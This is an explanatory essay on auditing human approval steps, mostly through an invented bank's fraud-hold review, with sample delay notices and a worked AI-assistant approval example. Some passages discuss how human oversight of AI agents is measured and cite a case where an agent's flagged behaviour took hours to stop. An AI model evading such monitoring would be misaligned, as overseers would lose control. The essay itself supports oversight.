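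The main argument against disclosing the limit is that people will keep their payments below it. Honest customers may do this too. If someone splits a £1,400 payment in two to avoid a wait, this can look like fraud, and the bank may hold both halves. A risk-score cut-off would also mean little to most customers, because someone like Marsh can't plan around a 0.56% probability of fraud that she can't calculate.

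The bank can compare what a clearer warning would save customers with what it would add to fraud losses. Suppose the warning let 95 of the 285 honest customers order early enough to avoid the £3 cost of waiting. Together they would save £285 a day. Each fraud that got past the hold because of the warning would cost £1,600 on average, since reviewers would have stopped 80% of such frauds. The warning would be worthwhile if it led to fewer than about one such fraud every five or six working days. The bank probably doesn't know in advance how many there would be, but it could try the warning with some customers and count them.

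Publishing the threshold makes the most sense when the people who wait have little reason to evade it, or when the rule still works once everyone knows it. A company can tell employees that its AI assistant needs approval to email more than 20 customers, as long as the software counts recipients over the whole day. A bank can tell customers which kinds of payment it often checks and how much time to allow, without revealing the score's inputs or cut-off.

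### Three sample notices

The details in all three are invented. The first is for Marsh's transfer, which she ordered at 10.14 on a Thursday.

| Wording | What it does |
|---|---|
| "We haven't sent your £1,400.00 to Harlow Building (account ending 4471) yet. The money is still in your account, but you can't spend it during the check." | Identifies the payment and tells her where the money is |
| "The payment is waiting for one of our fraud staff to review it." | Promises a person without pretending that the review has begun |
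| "We check some first payments to new accounts because criminals sometimes send false bank details in a builder's name." | Gives a reason that accuses nobody and could alert a victim |
| "If these details came by email or text, call the builder on a number you already had." | Gives her a way to uncover the most likely scam |
| "We decide nine in ten of these payments within an hour. You'll hear from us by 11.15, even if we need longer." | States the odds and promises an update |
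| "We'll decide by the end of Friday, or tell you by then why we need more time." | Sets an outer limit and covers a longer investigation |
| "Please don't send the money again or another way. You can cancel this payment in the app." | Helps prevent a double payment and leaves her in control |
| "The reviewer will see this payment and your recent account history." | Tells her what staff will read |
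| "To talk to us, call the number on the back of your card. We'll never ask for your password." | Offers a person and helps her recognise a fake notice |

The last line matters because criminals can easily disguise a scam as a message about a blocked payment. For the same reason, the bank should leave out links and phone numbers that they could imitate.

The second notice is for a disability claim under an American employer's benefit plan. The plan received the claim on 2 March, and its software has found conflicting dates.

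| Wording | What it does |
|---|---|
| "We haven't decided your disability claim yet. This is not a refusal." | Answers the question she is most likely to have |
| "Your form and your employer's form give different dates for your last day at work. A claims officer will look at both." | Gives a precise reason without assuming that she is wrong |
| "You can send us a payslip or a letter that shows the date. You don't need to fill in the claim form again." | Lets her speed up the review and avoid needless work |
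| "We decide nine in ten claims like yours within 20 days, which would be 22 March." | Turns past waits into a date |
| "Our deadline is 16 April. If the law allows us more time, we'll write before then to explain why and give you a new date." | Gives the latest date without hiding a possible extension |
| "If the wait will leave you unable to pay for rent or medicine, call us and we'll ask for an earlier review." | Finds the people whom delay hurts most |
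| "The claims officer, and possibly a doctor who advises the plan, will read the medical records you sent." | Names everyone likely to see sensitive data |
| "Call the claims team on the number above and quote claim 20817." | Connects her with someone who can find the case |

The claimant gets a more specific reason than Marsh does, because telling her about the conflicting dates helps her correct them and reveals little that a dishonest claimant could use.

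The third notice appears when an employee asks an AI assistant to email 340 customers at 2.05 p.m. on a Tuesday.

| Wording | What it does |
|---|---|
| "The assistant has not sent your email to 340 customers. It needs Priya Shah's approval." | Shows that the assistant is waiting for a person, not thinking |
| "A manager must approve any message that takes the day's total above 20 customers." | Reveals the threshold, including the running total |
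| "Priya hasn't opened the request yet. Managers answer nine in ten requests within three hours." | Gives the true state of the case and a realistic time |
| "If nobody answers by 5 p.m. tomorrow, the request will expire and the assistant won't send the email." | States the latest time and the default outcome |
| "The assistant can keep working on your sales report. If you edit the email, Priya will need to approve the new version." | Lets work continue and ties the approval to one version |
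| "Priya can see your request, the email and the list of recipients, but not the rest of your conversation." | Sets out what the approver can read |
| "Message Priya, or cancel the request." | Gives the user a way to ask for a decision or stop waiting |

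## Checking that the approval step works

If a bank's delay notice promises a review by fraud staff and an answer within an hour 90% of the time, the notice is honest only if the bank checks that both happen. The bank also needs to know whether the reviews stop fraud, which it can judge only by combining several measures.

| Measure | Where the number comes from | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
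| Catch rate | Planted test cases, and fraud reports about payments that reviewers released | Kinds of fraud that nobody planted or reported |
| False holds | Held payments that later proved honest | Whether fewer holds mean a better score or more missed fraud |
| Wrongful refusals | Appeals, and second looks at refused payments | Customers who gave up without complaining |
| Typical and worst waits | The times of the hold and the decision | What each wait cost the customer |
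| Abandoned requests | Payments that customers cancelled during the hold | Why they cancelled |
| Harm among cases never held | Fraud reports and random checks | Fraud that no victim or checker noticed |

A cancelled payment may mean that a customer gave up waiting to make a legitimate payment, or that the delay notice made a victim realise she was talking to a criminal. The bank can ask customers for their reason when they cancel in the app. It should also include cancelled payments when it measures waiting times, because leaving them out removes some of the longest waits.

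*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) proposes timing human oversight of AI agents from the agent's action until someone has fixed the problem. It cites an incident at OpenAI in which a monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the company took two and a half hours to stop the run. Measuring only the time to first review would have given a figure of three minutes and missed the delay in stopping the run.

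Pistillo and colleagues also want companies to measure the share of harmful actions that get past every layer of checking. At the invented bank, five of the day's 20 frauds never reach the reviewers. If the reviewers catch 80% of the other 15, they stop 12, which is 60% of the day's frauds, and the remaining 40% get through.

### Why an approval rate proves little

Reviewers who catch 80% of fraud approve three of the day's 15 held frauds and about 279 of the 285 honest payments, or 94% of what they see. Reviewers who catch 13.6% approve 13 of the frauds and the same number of honest payments, or 97%. The approval rates differ by three percentage points, but the weaker team lets through about £20,000 more fraud a day.

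An approval rate of 94% doesn't prove the reviewers are good, either. The weaker team would reach 94% if it wrongly refused 5.5% of honest customers instead of 2%. So would a team that refused 6% of payments at random, though it would stop less than one fraud a day. Anthropic's 97% approval figure for Claude Code is hard to interpret for the same reason.

Regulators more often ask how frequently reviewers agree with the software, which can be very different from the approval rate. The bank's software marks every held payment as suspicious, so a reviewer who releases 94% of them agrees with the software only 6% of the time.

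The British regulator ICO says in *How do we ensure individual rights in our AI systems?* that analysing how often, and why, reviewers accept or reject the system's output is a key part of risk monitoring. If reviewers routinely agree with the system and can't show that they genuinely assessed the cases, their decisions may count as solely automated. *Data subject rights* (2025), guidance from ADGM, a financial centre in Abu Dhabi, similarly recommends flagging routine agreement in risk reports.

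High agreement is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show whether the approval step works. The EDPS describes an external audit of VioGén, which Spanish police use to assess the risk of domestic violence. Officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. They could have reached that rate by rejecting every wrong recommendation and no others, which would be excellent review, or by rejecting recommendations at random, which would be useless. An auditor has to find out what happened to the women concerned, especially those the system rated as low risk, to tell which it was.

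A low rate of disagreement may also reflect pressure from managers. Polish employment advisers could overrule a system that sorted jobseekers into three categories, but according to the EDPS, some local managers discouraged or prohibited them from doing so.

Written reasons help if someone reads them. If a reviewer has typed "looks fine" 70 times in a day, her manager can see that she may not be examining the cases, which her approval rate alone would not show. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) also suggests testing reviewers periodically without the system's help. The bank could give two reviewers the same old cases, one with the risk score and one without, and see how much the score changes their answers.

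### Planting test cases

The most direct way to measure a catch rate is to put known frauds in the queue. The bank can take a fraud it confirmed last year, change the names and account numbers, and give it to a reviewer as an ordinary held payment. The software has to treat it as a test, so that no money moves if the reviewer releases it. If she phones the customer, a colleague has to answer as the customer.

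Suppose the reviewers catch 80 of 100 planted frauds. Their true catch rate on such cases could reasonably be anywhere from about 71% to 87% (the 95% confidence interval). If they catch 70 of the next 100, the drop could still be due to chance. For a single reviewer who catches 20 of 25, the interval is about 61% to 91%, so the bank can't yet tell whether she is better or worse than her colleagues.

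Airports have used this method for years. Their X-ray machines project pictures of guns, knives and bombs onto images of passengers' bags and record whether the security officer notices. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 officers at one European airport over four years. They asked how many tests it takes before differences between officers' scores mostly reflect skill.

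About 100 tests per officer gave a reliability of 0.7, so 70% of the variation between scores reflected real differences. That is enough to compare groups, but Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 for decisions that affect an individual, such as compulsory retraining. Reaching 0.8 took an average of 214 tests per officer. If the bank split five planted cases a day among four reviewers, each reviewer would need about eight months to complete 214. The airport also needed more tests as its officers' scores rose, because easy tests can't separate good officers from very good ones.

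Planted cases probably make reviewers look better than they are. The same airport sent people through security with real prohibited items in 1,184 covert tests. Officers found the item 79% of the time, a lower rate than for the projected pictures. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta et al., 2022) found that 34% of such images looked unrealistic, for instance because a gun was in an impossible position. Still, officers who scored well on the pictures were more likely to find the real items. A bank can therefore trust planted cases more for comparing reviewers, or this year with last year, than for estimating how much real fraud it stops.

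Pistillo and colleagues want similar tests of the people who oversee AI agents inside AI companies. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of agents' work a week, and people read about 50 of them. Outside testers have planted failures to see what the automated monitors miss, but Pistillo and colleagues report that nobody has published such a test of the human reviewers. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers measured people using a coding agent, which is a different job from reviewing flagged records.

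### What the tests do to reviewers and customers

Planting test cases changes the behaviour it measures, partly for the better. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students searched for a letter T among Ls when only one display in ten contained a T. Students missed fewer of the real Ts when the researchers added extra displays containing a T and gave feedback after each one. Later experiments suggested that the extra displays helped by making targets seem more common, and that feedback alone did not explain the benefit.

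The improvement was mostly limited to targets that resembled the planted ones. Detecting bank fraud is much more complicated than finding a letter, but the result is a reason to vary the tests. If every planted case is a fake builder's invoice, reviewers may get better at spotting fake invoices but no better at recognising a customer coached by a criminal. The bank should also keep planting cases, because a catch rate measured during a month of tests may fall once the tests stop.

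The tests can harm real customers by making them wait longer. The bank's four reviewers are already busy 94% of the time, so by the earlier queueing formula, five test cases a day would raise the average wait from 21 minutes to about 29. Planting the cases only in quiet hours would avoid this, but would measure the reviewers at their best. With a fifth reviewer, the test cases would add about 14 seconds to the average wait.

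The EDPS accepts planted anomalies only if they don't harm reviewers' performance or the people whose cases are under review. A hospital would struggle to meet this condition if reviewing a fictional patient's case made a real patient wait. It could test staff in separate sessions, but they would then know they were being tested.

Reviewers should know that the bank plants test cases, but not which ones. The airport's officers knew about its covert tests, and the airport discussed each result with those involved. If the bank kept its tests secret and reprimanded reviewers who failed, they would learn to refuse anything doubtful. They would then catch more of the planted cases but also refuse more honest customers. The bank can detect this by also planting some harmless cases.

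### Checking below the cut-off

The five frauds a day that score below the cut-off never reach a reviewer. The bank can look for them by checking a random sample of released payments. However, by the rule of three, finding no fraud in 300 checks would show only that the fraud rate among released payments is probably below 1%. The bank already expected that, because only 0.2% of all its transfers are fraudulent.

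To show that the rate is below 0.05%, the bank would need to check about 6,000 payments and find no fraud, which would take 600 hours and cost £30,000. It would almost certainly fail, because its true rate is just above 0.05% and a sample of 6,000 would contain about three frauds on average. The bank would have a four-in-five chance of finding no fraud only if the true rate were below one in 26,000.

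These figures also assume that the checkers recognise every fraud. If they catch 80%, finding nothing in 300 cases shows only that the rate is probably below 1.25%. If they catch 13.6%, the limit is about 7%.

The bank will find more if it concentrates on payments just below the cut-off. Suppose two of the five missed frauds are among the 500 highest-scoring payments it released. Checking 100 of these a day would find a fraud about every two and a half working days, compared with every 19 for a random sample. The EDPS recommends checking more often where risk is high or the system is unsure, and making sure the sample covers different groups of people. A few checks should stay random, because a new kind of fraud may get a very low score.

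Fraud reports from customers cover every released payment and cost little to collect. They arrive late, so the bank should wait several months before judging a month's payments. Some victims never report the fraud, and the bank can use random checks to estimate how many. If customers later report only half of the frauds the checkers found, the real total is probably about twice the reported one.

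### Payments the bank refused

Counting every refused payment as a caught fraud overstates the reviewers' catch rate, but the bank rarely learns which refused payments were fraudulent. Good reviewers refuse about 18 payments a day, 12 of them fraudulent, and release three frauds that victims later report. Counting all 18 as frauds would raise their apparent catch rate from 80% to 86%. The weaker team refuses two frauds and about six honest payments, and releases 13 frauds. Counting all its refusals as frauds would raise its apparent catch rate from 13.6% to 37%.

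Appeals fill part of this gap. If a customer returns with the builder's invoice and the payment proves genuine, the bank has found a wrongful refusal. But if the true wrongful refusal rate is 2% and only a third of wrongly refused customers complain, the bank will record a rate of 0.7%. Appeals may be few simply because the phone line is hard to reach.

It is better to follow up the refusals. The EDPS suggests auditing a sample of logged decisions, such as 10%, that includes both positive and negative outcomes. For the bank, that would be 30 held payments a day, but fewer than two of them would be refusals. Refusals are rare enough that someone could look at all of them again a week later, when the customer may have spoken to the builder and the receiving bank may have closed the account. In its audit guide *Human review*, the ICO also expects organisations to be able to re-review decisions,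 for instance if one reviewer has made serious errors.

The bank can learn more by releasing a few held payments without review. Suppose it chose ten a day at random from those with about a 1% risk. It would lose roughly £70 a day compared with reviewing them, and after 200 working days it would know the outcome of 2,000 payments. It would be wrong to release a payment without review if the bank had a concrete reason to suspect it, and indefensible to do the same with a prescription that looked fatal.

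### Who has to wait

Averages can hide a burden that falls mainly on one group. Suppose a fifth of the bank's transfers come from recent immigrants, and the daily figures look like this:

| | Recent immigrants | Other customers |
|---|---|---|
| Transfers | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Held for review | 101 | 199 |
| Fraudulent among those held | 1 (1%) | 14 (7%) |
| Honest transfers held | 100 (5%) | 185 (2.3%) |

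Honest immigrants are more than twice as likely as other honest customers to have a payment held, and held payments from immigrants are much less often fraudulent. If this continued for a month, the most likely explanation would be that the score overstates immigrants' risk, perhaps because a short account history raises it. To be more certain, the bank should compare how often payments with the same score are fraudulent in each group, since one group may have more payments far above the cut-off. It would be better to correct the score than to set a separate cut-off for immigrants, which could itself be unlawful discrimination.

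The bank should make the same comparison for waits and refusals. A phone call takes longer if the customer and the reviewer struggle to understand each other, and an unsure reviewer may refuse. The bank should compare small groups over several months. If a group makes up 5% of the honest customers held, it will have about six wrongful refusals a month, so nine in one month would prove little.

Review can also make unfairness worse. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes an experiment in which seeing a risk score did not make people's decisions more accurate. In some conditions it widened the racial disparity in those decisions, which testing the software alone would not have shown.

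Some people may get no real review. ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* examined how employers used software that scores job applicants. Most employers believed that their hiring managers made the decisions, but the evidence indicated that employers were using the tools to make solely automated decisions.

In one case study, the software marked candidates red, amber or green. The manager was trained to review all the scores, but concentrated on the green candidates and only glanced at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO regards those rejections as solely automated even though a person clicked the button. The overall average review time would not have revealed this, because the manager carefully reviewed only the candidates who were likely to succeed. Employers should therefore measure review time and reversals separately for each score band.

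According to Mondaq's *UK data regulator calls for review of automated recruitment*, the ICO expects employers who automate recruitment decisions to test regularly and review for bias monthly.

### Moving the cut-off

The bank should decide in advance which results will make it act, or it will be tempted to explain away the bad ones.

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| Payments just below the cut-off are fraudulent more often than the cut-off allows | Lower the cut-off or correct the score |
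| Payments just above it are almost never fraudulent | Raise the cut-off or correct the score |
| Reviewers miss many more planted frauds than before | Find the cause, then recalculate the cut-off |
| The supplier updates the software | Recheck the scores and retrain the reviewers |
| Reviewers refuse most of what a system proposes | Stop using the system until someone fixes it |

A small change in the catch rate isn't a reason to move the cut-off. As the catch rate rises across the interval from 71% to 87%, the cut-off given by the formula falls only from 0.63% to 0.52%, so 100 planted cases are enough for setting the cut-off. Errors in the score or in the cost of waiting matter more.

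A new system needs a new cut-off even if it is as accurate as the old one. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose accuracy without human review differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. One possible reason is that a system's errors take less review to catch if they cluster in cases that it marks as uncertain.

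If results fall outside the agreed limits, the ICO suggests temporarily increasing human scrutiny or going back to manual checks. Either step helps only if the organisation still has people who can do the work, because extra scrutiny from reviewers who miss most errors would mainly add delay.

### Relaxing approval for a good record

The more a mistake would cost, the longer an agent's record without mistakes needs to be before a company stops requiring approval. Suppose an AI agent pays suppliers, each review costs £5, reviewers catch 80% of mistakes and waiting costs nothing. If a mistake costs £200, review stops being worthwhile once the error rate falls below about 3%, and 96 payments in a row without a mistake are reasonable evidence of that. If a mistake costs £2,000, the company needs to see 960 such payments. If a mistake could cost £1 million, it needs to see 480,000, so in practice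 the agent's record can never justify removing approval for such payments. The company can cap their size instead.

The record has to show how actions turned out. A thousand approvals show only that reviewers found nothing to stop, and weak reviewers rarely find anything. The record also has to cover the same kind of work, since 960 correct payments to familiar suppliers are little evidence that a payment to a new supplier abroad will be correct. Pan makes the related point in The Business Times that banks need to revisit their escalation points as agents take on new tasks.

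Relaxing approval in stages is safer. The company might first let the agent make small payments to familiar suppliers without approval, and have a person check one in ten afterwards. If that person finds more mistakes than the agreed limit, or the agent's model changes, those payments need approval again.

### Removing the step

The bank's approval step costs £2,640 a day, and the frauds it holds would cost £30,000 if they went through, so reviewers cover their cost if they catch more than 8.8% of them. This standard is very low. The team that catches 13.6% meets it, even though automatically refusing every held payment would save the bank far more on the same figures. The bank should compare the step with the best alternative it could lawfully use, and with what a better screen or a lighter workload might achieve.

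If the reviewers still add less value than they cost, the bank should remove the step, unless the law requires a human reviewer or the bank needs someone to answer for the decision. If the bank keeps the step for accountability, it should say so openly and not count the step as protection against fraud.

Before removing the approval step everywhere, the bank can switch it off for a random share of low-risk payments and compare losses, waits and complaints with those for similar payments that still need approval. This trial can't measure deterrence, because criminals who avoid the bank for holding suspicious payments won't know which payments it has stopped reviewing. They may return once it reviews none, so the bank should watch fraud reports for several months after removing the step and keep enough trained reviewers to restart reviews.
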